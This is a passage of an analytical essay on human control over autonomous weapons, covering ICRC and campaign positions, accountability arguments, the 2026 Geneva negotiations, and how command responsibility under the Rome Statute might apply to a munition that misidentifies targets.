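The ICRC takes a similar approach but describes control differently. Its delegate told the UN weapons talks in September 2026 that the law requires humans to control a weapon's effects "in the circumstances of a specific attack", but does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself (United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026, automatic transcript). The user must be able to anticipate, direct and limit the weapon's effects.

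In a working paper for the same talks, the ICRC (2026) recommended a ban on autonomous weapons designed or used to target humans directly. It also recommended restricting other autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks. Under that restriction, these weapons could not be used against a farmhouse that is a lawful target only because troops have moved into it.

| Who | What they demand | What it applies to | May the munition dive after the jamming? |
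|---|---|---|---|
| ICRAC, 2010 | Machines must not determine the use of force. | Each engagement, read literally | No |
| Asaro, 2012 | A human must determine that lethal force is legitimate. | Each case, which most naturally means each engagement | No |
| Article 36, 2016 | Humans must meaningfully control an attack with limits in space and time. | Each attack | Perhaps, if the hour's search is one attack and the commander knew enough |
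| ICRAC, 2018 | The commander must also be able to react to changes and stop the attack. | Each attack, while it is under way | No |
| Stop Killer Robots, 2026 | States must ban weapons that target people or escape meaningful control, and restrict others. | Types of weapon and their use | Perhaps, depending on what counts as control |
| ICRC, 2026 | Users must control the weapon's effects. | Each attack | Perhaps, if the commander could foresee and limit the effects |

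Article 36 and the ICRC therefore disagree with those who defend deciding in advance mainly about how large an attack may be and how much the commander must know. Roorda, who wants the person launching a weapon to be convinced of its effects, could accept most of what the ICRC asks, but ICRAC's demands are much harder to reconcile with his view.

### Can anyone fairly answer for the strike?

Robert Sparrow, an Australian philosopher and another co-founder of ICRAC, made the best-known moral argument in *Killer Robots* (2007). He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have surrendered. It does so for a reason, perhaps that guarding the prisoners would take too many troops, and not because of a malfunction. A human pilot who did this would be a war criminal, so Sparrow asks who is to blame when there is no pilot.

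Sparrow argues against blaming the programmers, because they may have warned the buyers that the machine could attack the wrong people, and because its choices depend less on what they wrote as it learns from experience. Commanding officers are already held responsible for bombs that miss. But if the machine really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders do not determine whom it attacks, so Sparrow thinks it unfair to blame the officer. He also rejects blaming the machine, because he thinks nobody can punish something that cannot suffer.

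Sparrow compares these weapons to child soldiers, who make choices their commanders do not fully control but are too young to bear full blame for them. He holds that people may fight justly only if someone can fairly be held responsible for the deaths they cause, and that we owe this even to our enemies. He concludes that it is wrong to use a weapon if nobody can be held responsible for the people it kills.

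In *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare* (2015), Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens reply that an officer of high enough standing could freely accept responsibility beforehand for whatever the machine does, including what nobody can predict. The officer would knowingly accept this along with the prestige of the post, so holding him or her responsible would not be unfair. They do not claim that this would make autonomous weapons acceptable in other respects.

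Consent makes it fairer to penalize an officer, but it doesn't show that the officer did anything wrong. A parent who guarantees a son's loan can fairly be made to repay it without having spent the money. If dead soldiers' families ask who decided to kill their relatives, pointing to a general's signature from the year before doesn't answer them well. The argument also depends on the consent being voluntary, and an officer who would lose a promotion by refusing has not consented freely enough.

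In *Military Robots and the Question of Responsibility* (2014), the Dutch scholars Lambèr Royakkers and Peter Olsthoorn argue that the officer who deploys the weapon is still responsible. They reason that commanding officers are normally responsible for what their forces do, and that this does not change when those forces use remotely controlled robots or autonomous robots that do not learn.

Sparrow's argument is about machines that reach their own conclusions, and it is weakest when applied to the kind of autonomous robot that Royakkers and Olsthoorn discuss. The munition in the valley compares what its sensors detect with a fixed profile. If it hits an excavator and the brigade commander knew that it sometimes misidentifies excavators as tanks, the commander took that risk and can fairly be held responsible. Blame is harder to assign for a mistake that nobody could have expected, but Miller's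 faulty bomb raises the same difficulty.

The example of the *Fitzgerald* doesn't refute Sparrow's point, because the officer of the deck could be blamed for her own decisions. If a machine had been in her place, the captain would still have been accountable, but perhaps nobody would have been to blame.

The argument therefore supports a ban on weapons that behave in ways their commanders cannot foresee. It gives less support to a rule that a human must decide on each attack, because a commander who understands a predictable weapon can be held responsible for what it does over several attacks.

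### Judgement about killing

Asaro's argument would hold even if everyone agreed on whom to blame. He compares the decision to kill with a criminal trial. A state that replaced judges with software would deny people a trial even if the verdicts stayed the same, because a trial requires someone to weigh the evidence, consider how the law applies and take the defendant's side seriously. The law of war also requires judgement, particularly about proportionality, because there is no agreed formula for weighing civilian lives against military gains such as destroyed tanks.

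The comparison with a trial has an obvious weakness, since no soldier gets a hearing before a lawful attack. Gunners have long shelled positions without considering each man in them. Asaro can answer that somebody judged that shelling the position was justified, but a defender of deciding in advance can say the same about the valley. To rule out the munition's dive as well, Asaro has to show why a person must judge the particular vehicle at the time of the attack.

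The best reason to require a human decision on each attack is probably that proportionality depends on what is near the target. If villagers walk up to a tank after the weapon is launched, nobody has weighed their lives against the value of destroying the tank. This is a strong argument for requiring a human decision wherever civilians may be present, but over an empty stretch of sea that person would have little to judge.

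Christof Heyns, the former UN rapporteur, based a related argument on dignity. He thought that letting a machine determine when to use force against people reduces them to objects, because nobody considers whether a particular person should die. On this view, a more accurate sensor would not solve the problem, because the wrong lies in how the decision is made. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher doubts that dignity can support such a strong conclusion. He argues that it makes little difference to the victims whether the weapon that kills them has a crew, and that the use of some older weapons shows as little regard for people.

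Birnbacher's comparison is persuasive for a person hit by an unguided rocket, because no one considered that person either. But it doesn't show that the rocket was acceptable, and campaigners who also oppose anti-personnel mines are at least consistent. The dignity argument applies most directly to weapons that search for people, which helps explain why Stop Killer Robots and the ICRC want to ban those completely while allowing some that search for missiles or vehicles. Weapons that search only for objects will still often kill people, because vehicles such as tanks have crews.

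### The freedom to hold back

The law of war lets soldiers kill enemy combatants in many situations where they do not have to. A sleeping or retreating soldier is usually a lawful target unless he has surrendered or is too badly hurt to fight. Yuval Shany and Yahli Shereshevsky, two Israeli international lawyers, argued in 2025 that the freedom to hold back in such cases is valuable in itself.

George Orwell described sparing an enemy soldier in the Spanish Civil War, when the rules left him free to shoot or not. He was lying in wait when the soldier ran along the top of a trench, half dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not shoot, partly because a man in that state no longer looked to him like a fascist.

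If an autonomous weapon attacks everything that matches its target profile, attacks that the law permits but does not require become almost automatic. In the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell decided not to shoot an enemy soldier who was holding up his trousers as he ran. Programmers could write a rule for that case, but Orwell changed his mind because of something he saw that nobody had thought to mention. A commander can write restraint into the limits of a mission, but only for situations that he or she has imagined.

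This argument is more demanding than the others. A commander who decides on an attack against twelve tanks can spare all twelve, but cannot spare only the crew that has stopped to help a wounded villager unless someone sees each target before the strike. Much ordinary warfare would also fail this test, because artillery crews rarely see the people they kill. Proponents of the argument need to explain why that is acceptable.

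Discretion can also be unfair, since a soldier may spare an enemy who resembles his brother and shoot one who doesn't. Still, the law sets an upper limit on violence, and a soldier who is free to stay below it can only reduce the killing on that occasion. The loss of this discretion would be greatest with weapons that hunt people at close range and very small with a gun that shoots down missiles.

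### A platoon leader's mistake

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) argues for this view from his own experience. In August 2009 he was leading a platoon of US Army Rangers in the Khowst mountains of Afghanistan, twenty hours into a twenty-seven-hour firefight. Radio intercepts indicated that enemy fighters were following his patrol and closing in. His snipers reported enemy movement and his machine-gun team confirmed it, so he authorised them to fire. They fired at the wrong place, and two Rangers were wounded. He immediately told his commander that the decision and the responsibility were his.

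Ramos thinks software might have helped him by combining the sensor feeds and flagging contradictions, but he objects to letting it decide. He writes that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, where there is little to confuse them. On a ruined street, a child crouching by the road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and a soldier has to infer which from the context. Ramos believes that AI cannot do this, however much data and computing power it has, because it computes probabilities and does not judge.

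That is a strong claim about future technology, and his own story does little to support it. A trained officer used his judgement when all his sources of information agreed, and he was wrong. A supporter of autonomous weapons could use the same story to argue for a machine that does not get tired.

The story is better evidence about responsibility. Ramos had not found the target himself, and he relied on what others saw through their scopes, much as an operator relies on a sensor. But he knew what was at stake, he could have waited, and he could say immediately afterwards who had decided. His conclusion also does not cover all attacks. He would apply it to close combat on the ground but might let a machine fire over the open sea.

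### Heller's attack on the idealised soldier

Kevin Jon Heller, an international lawyer, argues in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that critics of autonomous weapons compare them with an imagined soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and keeps destructive emotions in check. He cites decades of psychological research to show that people do none of these things reliably, least of all in combat. Fear, anger and exhaustion distort soldiers' perception, and soldiers tend to interpret new information as confirming what they already believe. Their compassion is also unreliable, and those who have just lost friends may feel very little of it for the enemy.

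Heller's argument weakens the claim that humans must decide because they decide better. Whether they do is a factual question, and the answer probably differs between fighting in a ruined street and intercepting an incoming missile. People who approve a machine's proposals may also trust those proposals too readily.

In *Crimes of Dispassion* (2023), Neil Renic and Elke Schwarz reject the idea that removing emotion makes killing more humane. They point out that some of the worst atrocities in history were systematic and carried out by people calmly following procedures. They argue that autonomous weapons would encourage armed forces to devalue the people they target, and would weaken the moral agency of those who kill. Their argument does not show, however, that any particular weapon would kill more civilians than human soldiers do.

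Heller's critics can also say that the case for a human decision does not depend on humans being admirable. Sparrow requires someone who can fairly be blamed, and a tired, biased lieutenant often can be. Shany and Shereshevsky require someone who is able to hold back, even if many soldiers would not. Flawed humans are also involved whatever the weapon, because people write its target profile, choose where it is used and decide that the tests were good enough. An autonomous weapon can repeat one of their mistakes many times before anybody notices.

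### A sliding scale

Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini, an Italian lawyer and an Italian philosopher, propose that the amount of human control should depend on the mission. In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (2021), they give the human three jobs. The person should catch the weapon's failures before they kill someone, be there to answer for violations, and make sure that a moral agent takes the decisions that affect people's lives. They adapt a five-level scale from Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist and co-founder of ICRAC:

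1. A human selects the target and starts the attack.
2. A program suggests targets and a human chooses among them.
3. A program selects a target and a human must approve it.
4. A program selects a target and attacks unless a supervisor vetoes it in time.
5. A program selects and attacks targets in line with goals that people set at the planning or activation stage, and no human is involved after that.

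The default is one of the first two levels. A force may use less control only where states have agreed on an exception, which they would base on the mission, its location and how the weapon works. A ship's missile defence could operate at the fourth level, since it fires at objects and the crew has no time to approve each shot. An attack on tanks in an inhabited valley would stay at the default. In the example, the munition was at the fourth level while the operator watched, and it dropped to the fifth when the link failed. In 2021, the Dutch councils considered the fifth level incompatible with the law.

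This explains why Phalanx seems acceptable and a munition hunting people in a town does not, without defining either as non-autonomous. It also fits Ramos's distinction between the ocean and the street. The exceptions are difficult to agree on because every armed force that wants a particular weapon has a reason to argue that its missions belong on the list. States at the UN talks have struggled to agree on much more general wording.

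### The text negotiated in Geneva

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict weapons including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus. In 2023 they told a group of governmental experts to draw up elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons, without deciding whether it would be binding. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, circulated a draft and kept revising it.

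The CCW Group of Governmental Experts' *Rolling Text* (2025) required "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The wording omits "meaningful", and a side event at the September 2026 talks had "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title, according to UNODA (2026), the UN disarmament office. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* recounts that the chair had asked delegates whether people could sometimes exercise this judgement and control indirectly, for instance before the weapon selects and engages a target.

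In the final week, the chair proposed changing "human judgment and control" to "control and human judgment". Israel's delegate welcomed this because the original phrase, as a single concept, could suggest that a person must control the weapon while it operates. Israel wanted design, mission planning and the decision to activate the weapon to count as ways of exercising judgment.

Singapore objected to a proposal that people remain able to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Its delegate said that in air defence, threats arrive within seconds and nobody could intervene meaningfully. Canada thought control could be direct or indirect and could come before or during an attack. Bangladesh worried that indirect control would reduce the human role to something "merely remote or procedural". Panama wanted to keep human control partly so that courts could determine who was responsible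 if the use of a weapon broke the law.

The delegates also argued about practical limits on the types of target, the area, the duration and the scale of an operation. The ICRC wanted to require that users be able to apply all of these limits, and pointed out that the draft set no maximum area or period. It wanted to restore an earlier version's reference to the number of engagements, which would have made it harder to call a week of strikes across a province one attack. Canada did not think the limits were cumulative obligations.

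Greece wanted people to exercise judgement and control within an appropriate human chain of command. Armenia's delegate welcomed the fact that the draft of 3 September kept "a responsible human chain of command and control", according to the United Nations transcript for that day. A munition that chooses which tank to hit is compatible with a human chain of command if someone in the chain sent it and is accountable for it. The wording therefore preserves the commander's role without specifying how much of each attack the commander must decide.

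The same draft dropped a passage on weapons that cannot be used lawfully. In the December version, states were to refrain from making, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring such weapons, with narrow exceptions for training and countermeasures. The chair removed the passage because some delegations thought "shall" sounded like treaty language, while "should" might weaken duties that states already had.

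The chair also recorded how the group understood its description of an autonomous weapon. In the United Nations transcript of that session, he distinguishes between a particular formation that the attackers have identified and a category of targets within which the system itself decides what to hit. The US directive draws much the same line. But the chair added that what matters is a system's capabilities. So the munition in the valley would apparently count as autonomous even if its commander sent it after one known column of tanks, whereas that use could make it semi-autonomous under the directive.

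The group adopted its final report by consensus on the night of 4 September. When the chair presented it to the committee that prepared the next review conference, he described a requirement for control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law, and measures for exercising them. His account is in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, another automatic transcript. As he described it, the requirement is for lawful results and does not amount to a rule that a human must approve each engagement.

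Türkiye stated for the record that the wording set no new legal standard and did not require constant, direct control of a weapon in every phase of its use. In its view, a weapon could perform autonomous functions within limits that a human had authorised earlier. The chair's description does not rule out this reading, though other states may read the text more strictly.

Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* reported that Nicole van Rooijen, who directs Stop Killer Robots, complained that states had diluted three years of work on the text in the last hours. It also said that Washington had sought flexibility on human judgement. Austria's delegate said that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute, but still called the agreement on core elements no minor feat.

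### What the Review Conference decided

The Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 and ended early on Saturday 21 November. Before it opened, Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a binding protocol (Human Rights Watch, *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat*, 2026). Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, drawing on Reuters, reports that about 100 countries supported introducing binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan.

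The conference instead gave the group of experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate one immediately, and pointed out that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had called for negotiations on an instrument the month before.

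Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who presided over the conference, said that states would decide at the end of the process whether the text would be binding, non-binding or a mixture, according to Yeni Şafak's *Cenevre'de ölümcül otonom silahlar için mutabakat sağlandı*. Russia had already told the preparatory committee that human control was important but that each state should choose its form. Because the convention works by consensus, Russia or any other party can block a stricter rule.

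## Whether a weapon can stand in for a subordinate

Some defenders of autonomous weapons apply the logic of mission command to machines. Their argument has three steps:

1. Command allows subordinates to decide.
2. An autonomous weapon takes the place of a subordinate.
3. A commander therefore does not have to make the weapon's decisions.

US, NATO, Dutch and French doctrine all support the first step. The second step, treating the weapon as a subordinate, is harder to defend. If a subordinate is anything that carries out an order, then the munition in the valley is a subordinate, but so is a torpedo, and nobody draws conclusions about command from torpedoes. The argument works only if the weapon shares whatever makes it acceptable for a commander to leave a decision to a lieutenant.

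International law offers a good test, because courts have to establish who counts as a subordinate before they can convict a commander for a subordinate's crimes.

### What the law requires

The Hague Regulations of 1899 gave a militia the rights of an army only if it met certain conditions, including being "commanded by a person responsible for his subordinates". Article 43 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, applies a similar idea to all armed forces. They must be under a command that is responsible to its side for its subordinates' conduct, and they must have a disciplinary system that enforces the law of war.

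Article 87 obliges states to require commanders to prevent breaches by the people under their control, to suppress and report any that occur, and to make sure their troops know their obligations. Commanders must also start disciplinary or criminal proceedings where appropriate. Under Article 86, superiors share responsibility for a subordinate's breach if they knew of it, or should have known of it from the information they had, and did not take all feasible measures within their power.

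Article 28 of the Rome Statute turns this into a rule that the International Criminal Court (ICC) can apply. To convict a military commander, prosecutors must prove five things:

1. The commander had effective command and control, or effective authority and control, over the forces. Rank alone does not prove this. The commander must have had the practical ability to prevent or repress the crimes, or to refer them to the authorities.
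2. Those forces committed a crime that the court can try, such as a war crime.
3. The commander knew, or in the circumstances should have known, that they were committing it or about to do so.
4. The commander did not take all necessary and reasonable measures within his or her power to prevent or repress the crime, or to refer it for investigation.
5. The crime resulted from the commander's failure to control the forces properly. Judges disagree about how close this link must be, and a failure to punish a crime cannot have caused it.

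The third element is unusually favourable to prosecutors. Most war crimes require intent, but a commander can be guilty under Article 28 because he or she negligently failed to find something out. The doctrine therefore appeals to lawyers looking for someone to hold liable when an autonomous weapon kills the wrong person.

### Two absent commanders

General Tomoyuki Yamashita took command of Japanese forces in the Philippines in October 1944, shortly before the Americans landed. Over the following months, troops formally under his command killed tens of thousands of civilians, many of them in Manila. Yamashita spent much of that time in the mountains of northern Luzon. He said that he had neither ordered the killings nor known about them, and that American attacks had wrecked his communications. An American military commission convicted him in December 1945 of failing to control his troops.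 The US Supreme Court refused to intervene, and the army hanged him in February 1946.

The Supreme Court's decision in *Yamashita* is weak authority for any particular level of knowledge. The majority held that commanders must take the measures within their power to protect prisoners and civilians, but it expressly declined to assess the evidence and did not decide what Yamashita knew or could have found out. In *Autonomous weapons systems* (2016), the American law professor Geoffrey Corn nevertheless traces the "should have known" standard to this decision.

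Justice Frank Murphy objected in his dissent that American forces had done everything they could to destroy Yamashita's control over his troops, and that prosecutors then blamed him for lacking it. The brigade commander in the valley could make a similar objection about the enemy's jamming, but it would be less persuasive because the commander chose to send a munition that would keep attacking without a link.

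Jean-Pierre Bemba, who led a Congolese rebel movement, sent troops into the Central African Republic in 2002 to support its president. The troops murdered, raped and looted while Bemba directed his movement mostly from Congo. An ICC trial chamber unanimously convicted him as a military commander in 2016 and sentenced him to 18 years in prison (International Justice Monitor, 2018). In June 2018, the Appeals Chamber acquitted him by three votes to two.

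According to the ICC, the majority found two serious errors. The trial judges had convicted Bemba of some acts outside the charges and had misjudged which measures he could have taken as a "remote commander" with troops in a foreign country. He had set up inquiries and put a few soldiers on trial, but the trial judges considered this inadequate. According to a passage of the appeal judgment reproduced in *Commanders' duty and the administration of justice* (2018), judges cannot fault a commander's measures "merely because of shortfalls in their execution".

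The two dissenting judges disagreed on both points, according to the ICC's *Questions and Answers on the Appeals Judgment in the Bemba case* (2018). Amnesty International complained in *Making sense of command responsibility* that the finding about remote command raised issues the judgment did not adequately address.

Neither error concerned what Bemba knew, so the acquittal does not settle how much an absent commander must find out. It suggests that a court should judge commanders by what they could realistically do from where they were. That standard is of limited help to the commander of an autonomous weapon, because almost every measure a court could expect has to come before launch, when distance does not excuse a failure to act. Bemba had difficulty investigating and prosecuting people in another country, whereas the brigade commander has no one to investigate and can do nothing more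 once the link fails.

### A relation between persons

In *A Weapon is No Subordinate* (2023), Alessandra Spadaro, an international lawyer at Utrecht University, rejects the comparison between weapons and subordinates. She argues that command responsibility requires a relation between two people, and that controlling a tool is a different kind of control.

The trial chamber in the Bemba case listed ten signs that a commander has effective control. Some could apply to a munition, such as the power to give orders, to send forces into a fight and to withdraw them, but others could not, such as the power to promote and discipline, or whether the commander represents an ideology that the troops share. Spadaro points out that commanders can also withdraw, replace or restrict ordinary weapons such as howitzers, which nobody considers subordinates. The list supports her, because one of the ten signs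 is the commander's control over "the means to wage war", including weapons. The judges treated weapons as something that helps a commander control the forces.

She also considers how commanders get people to obey the law. Training relies on soldiers having common sense and some basic morality, and the threat of punishment deters some whom training does not reach. Neither works on a munition. Like the French ethics committee, she adds that a weapon cannot take on the responsibility that comes with delegated authority.

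Spadaro next argues that a machine cannot commit the underlying crime. A war crime normally requires a guilty state of mind as well as a harmful act, and she sees no good reason to drop that requirement when the "subordinate" is a machine. The commander also could not punish the machine or send it for trial. Effective control in the legal sense means being able to do these things, so she concludes that the commander could not have effective control over the machine.

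The point about punishment is less convincing than the one about the crime. The trial chamber defined effective control as the ability to prevent crimes *or* repress them *or* refer them to the authorities. A commander who can stop a munition arguably has the first ability, even if the other two make no sense for a weapon.

The doctrine still applies to the people who use the weapon. If an operator deliberately attacks a village with a munition and the brigade commander does nothing, the operator has committed a crime and the commander may be liable for failing to prevent or punish it. But if the munition unexpectedly attacks the village by itself, the operator probably lacked the necessary intent, in which case there is no crime for which the commander could be liable. Like Miller, Spadaro accepts this excuse only for the first malfunction. After that, the commander may have to withdraw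 the weapon until engineers fix it.

She cites a study in which staff of the Dutch defence ministry attributed more agency to an autonomous weapon than to a drone with a human operator. This helps explain why people find it natural to compare such a weapon to a subordinate, but it is irrelevant to whether the comparison is correct. In 2019, the states at the UN talks agreed on guiding principles under which such weapons should not be treated as human and accountability cannot be transferred to machines.

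### The case for treating a weapon as a subordinate

Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), two international lawyers at the University of Sheffield, make the opposing case in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*. They argue that a commander who launches a weapon to kill civilians is directly liable for a war crime. But if the weapon chooses targets in a complex and changing environment, the commander may not have intended or known about the unlawful attack, which could leave a gap in direct liability. They therefore turn to command responsibility, which has a lower standard of knowledge.

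Some argue that an autonomous weapon operates within a system of command and control, as a soldier does. People plan its mission, give it instructions, supervise it and correct it. Soldiers also make independent decisions within such a system and are still subordinates. But commanders control soldiers through personal and institutional means, and weapons through technical ones.

Buchan and Tsagourias argue that commanders cannot excuse their ignorance of a weapon by saying the technology was too complicated. They must learn the weapon's limits, question what it reports, follow news of defects and install updates that would make it more accurate. A reasonable commander may not be able to predict everything a learning weapon will do, but would not deploy it where its behaviour was unpredictable.

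They deal with the duty to punish by reading "repress" broadly. The Bemba trial chamber defined the term with words such as "subdue" and "restrain", so a commander could repress a weapon's crime by having the weapon reprogrammed or withdrawn. A commander who can no longer reach a cyber weapon inside an enemy network might even have to warn the enemy.

Their account of control creates a problem for the whole proposal. They accept that a weapon pursuing its own goal outside the commander's framework is beyond effective control, so command responsibility cannot apply. They also have doubts about weapons that nobody can contact, such as Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges inside a network its operators could not reach. The doctrine therefore works best for closely supervised weapons, whose commanders are also the easiest to convict directly, and becomes less useful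 as weapons become more autonomous.

They offer two answers to the objection that a weapon cannot commit a crime. The first is that a weapon can have something like intent, because it can register that a target is present and that an attack will destroy it. Even if a court accepted this, it would not answer the objection in the most likely cases. A munition that mistakes an excavator for a tank has registered a tank, and a human gunner who honestly made the same mistake would not be guilty of intentionally attacking a civilian.

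They prefer the second answer, that the harmful act is enough. They point out that a commander remains liable when a soldier who kills civilians has an excuse such as mental impairment. Spadaro replies that excuses are exceptional, whereas a machine never has a guilty mind. The second answer could also make a commander criminally liable for honest mistakes by human gunners, whenever he or she should have foreseen them. That would be a large extension of the criminal law, mostly unrelated to machines.

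Whether a weapon can stand in for a subordinate depends largely on what the commander is punished for. Buchan and Tsagourias see command responsibility as punishment for the commander's own neglect of duty, as the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia did in one judgment. On that view, whether the subordinate had a guilty mind matters less. But Article 28 makes commanders responsible "for" the crimes of their forces, and Spadaro notes that most scholars and judges read it that way. A state that wanted to apply the duty-based version to weapons could more simply create an offence of negligently deploying one, without calling the weapon a subordinate.

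### Corn's comparison with trained soldiers

Corn, whom Buchan and Tsagourias cite when they draw their analogy, writes that soldiers "are, and have always been" autonomous weapon systems, because they use their own judgement in battle. No training can guarantee that they will use that judgement lawfully, but armies accept this risk because training and discipline make lawful conduct likely. Corn argues that states should not demand perfection from machines either.

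But Corn does not conclude that the weapon is a subordinate. A soldier keeps learning after basic training, from the unit's commander and from what the unit tolerates. The field commander has no comparable influence over a truly autonomous weapon, because others settled its reasoning during development, and so must take its judgement largely on trust. Corn compares the weapon to a replacement who goes into combat straight from basic training, before any training with the unit. But he thinks the commander has less influence over the weapon than over this soldier, who starts absorbing the unit's culture immediately.

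He therefore wants such a weapon to meet a higher standard than a new soldier before anyone may use it. He thinks experts can find faults in software more reliably than in people, whose defects may stay hidden until they commit a crime. This seems optimistic for software that learns from examples, because its developers often cannot explain why it produces a particular result.

An army can treat a weapon as a subordinate for planning purposes even if a court would not. A staff officer can assign a sector to twenty drones much as to a platoon. A defender of the three-step argument could therefore reply that the objections above concern only criminal law. But Corn's doubts are about command in practice as well as liability. He expects good commanders to hesitate before using machines to replace trusted people who understand their intent.

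### The weapon as a tool

If the munition is a tool, the brigade commander used it to attack, and the operator who launched it may have too, so their liability is direct. Under the Rome Statute, a person can commit a crime alone, jointly with others or through another person, and can also be liable for ordering it. Prosecutors have to prove what the people who used the munition intended and knew, but not that the munition itself did anything wrong.

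This undermines the three-step argument more than it may seem to. When a commander leaves a decision to a lieutenant, the lieutenant also has a legal duty to tell tanks from excavators and can go to prison for deliberately attacking the wrong one. If the decision is left to a munition, nobody else has taken on that duty at the moment of the strike, so it stays with the people who planned and ordered the attack. They may still have acted lawfully, but they have to defend the strike as their own decision and cannot say that they delegated it.

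The mental element is the main difficulty. In a report for SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, Bo, Bruun and Boulanin (2022), in *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, distinguish several states of mind that different legal systems recognise. Applied to a munition that kills the driver of an excavator, they give roughly these results:

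| State of mind | The commander in the valley | War crime under Additional Protocol I? | War crime under the Rome Statute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct intent | Wants to kill the driver | Yes | Yes |
| Indirect intent | Wants to destroy tanks, but is virtually certain that the munition will hit the excavator | Yes | Yes |
| Recklessness | Knows there is a serious risk to the driver and takes it without good reason | Probably, since the ICRC's commentary and some international judgments include recklessness | Probably not, in the view of many scholars |
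| Negligence | Does not see the risk, but a careful commander would have | No | No |
| Accident | Could not have foreseen the risk | No | No |

The two treaties also differ in that an unlawful attack of this kind must cause death or injury to be a war crime under Additional Protocol I, but not under the Rome Statute. France and the Netherlands have joined both treaties, and the United States has joined neither.

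Recklessness matters because commanders will rarely want an autonomous weapon to hit civilians, and will rarely be certain that it will. More often, they will know that it makes mistakes at some rate, but not when it will make one. Suppose the munition mistakes an excavator for a tank one time in ten, and the commander knows that an excavator is working in the valley. A ten per cent risk is far below virtual certainty, so the commander probably commits no crime under the Rome Statute. But a court that accepts recklessness could convict if there was no good reason to take that risk.

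If the commander sends thirty munitions over a month, each passes an excavator and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one excavator is hit is about 96 per cent. The commander can then be almost certain that a civilian driver will die without being certain about any single launch. It is unclear whether a court should consider each launch or the whole month. If it considers each launch separately, the commander may never have the intent that the Rome Statute requires.

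A recklessness standard should not make every risk criminal, since almost any attack near civilians carries some risk. Prosecutors would have to show that the commander saw the risk and had no adequate justification for taking it. Evidence might come from the weapon's manual. Bo and colleagues report that a weapon's users can normally rely on earlier testing and legal review, but that using it outside the conditions approved in that review could help prove intent or knowledge.

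The law is also unsettled on whether a person can commit a war crime by failing to act. States could not agree on a general rule about omissions when they negotiated the Rome Statute. If the operator had watched the munition turn towards the excavator before the jamming began and had not pressed the abort button, it is unclear whether the operator would have committed a war crime.

### Officials who buy and approve weapons

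Field commanders have so little influence over how a truly autonomous weapon makes decisions that Corn wants to move liability to the officials who procure and approve it. If a weapon causes a violation of the law and the approval process was objectively inadequate, the official who approved the weapon would be criminally responsible for foreseeable failures. Corn expects this to make officials more cautious and to stop them from leaving the decision to engineers and legal advisers.

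He admits that existing doctrine does not support this. Procurement officials seldom command anyone, and they don't command the brigade. Buchan and Tsagourias exclude them from command responsibility, along with manufacturers and most programmers, because none of these people has effective control over the weapon in the field. They make an exception for a programmer who, in very unusual circumstances, shares control of an operation with its commander.

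Ordinary rules on helping with a crime are not much use either. The Rome Statute requires the helper to act for the purpose of facilitating the crime, and an official who approves a faulty weapon normally wants it to work. Spadaro adds that prosecutors would have to link work done years earlier, possibly in peacetime, to a particular armed conflict and crime.

Corn is right that a field commander cannot discover some faults. But the proposal fits the munition in the valley less well than a robot that replaces infantry in close combat, because the brigade commander chose the valley, the hour and the type of target. An official might reasonably approve the munition for open desert, and a commander might then use it beside a building site. Making officials liable for bad approvals would therefore be a useful addition to the commander's liability but a poor replacement for it.

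### The responsibility of the state

A state can be responsible without anyone being guilty of a crime. A claimant has to show that conduct attributable to the state broke one of its international obligations. Under Additional Protocol I, a state is responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do. Since one of those members launched the munition, it doesn't matter that the munition itself is not a member of the armed forces.

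State responsibility suits autonomous weapons in some ways, because many people contribute to what the weapons do. Bo and colleagues note that a state can also be responsible for omissions. A state that fails to carry out the proper review of a new weapon required by Article 36 of the Protocol breaches its own obligation, even if a private company made the software error. The company's conduct is attributable to the state only in certain cases, such as when the company acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. A state that supplies such a weapon to an ally, knowing the ally will use it unlawfully, may also be responsible.

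State responsibility does not cover every death that looks wrongful, though. If everyone took reasonable precautions and the munition still hit the excavator, there may have been no breach. If there was a breach, the usual remedy is compensation or another form of reparation, which does not punish anyone. The driver's family might also depend on their own government to bring the claim.

### One strike, followed through both routes

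Before the launch, the brigade commander had read a test report showing that the munition mistook excavators for tanks in one encounter out of ten. The commander also knew that a road crew had been working in the valley that week, but did not check whether it was still there. A sergeant who knew none of this launched the munition on the commander's order. After the jamming, it hit an excavator and killed the driver.

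| Route | What someone must prove | Who would answer | Where the proof may fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| The munition is the subordinate | The commander effectively controlled it, it committed a crime, and the commander should have known and prevented this | The commander | The munition had no guilty mind, and the commander had lost contact with it |
| The sergeant is the subordinate | The sergeant committed a crime that the commander should have prevented or punished | The sergeant and the commander | The sergeant expected the munition to hit a tank and knew of no danger |
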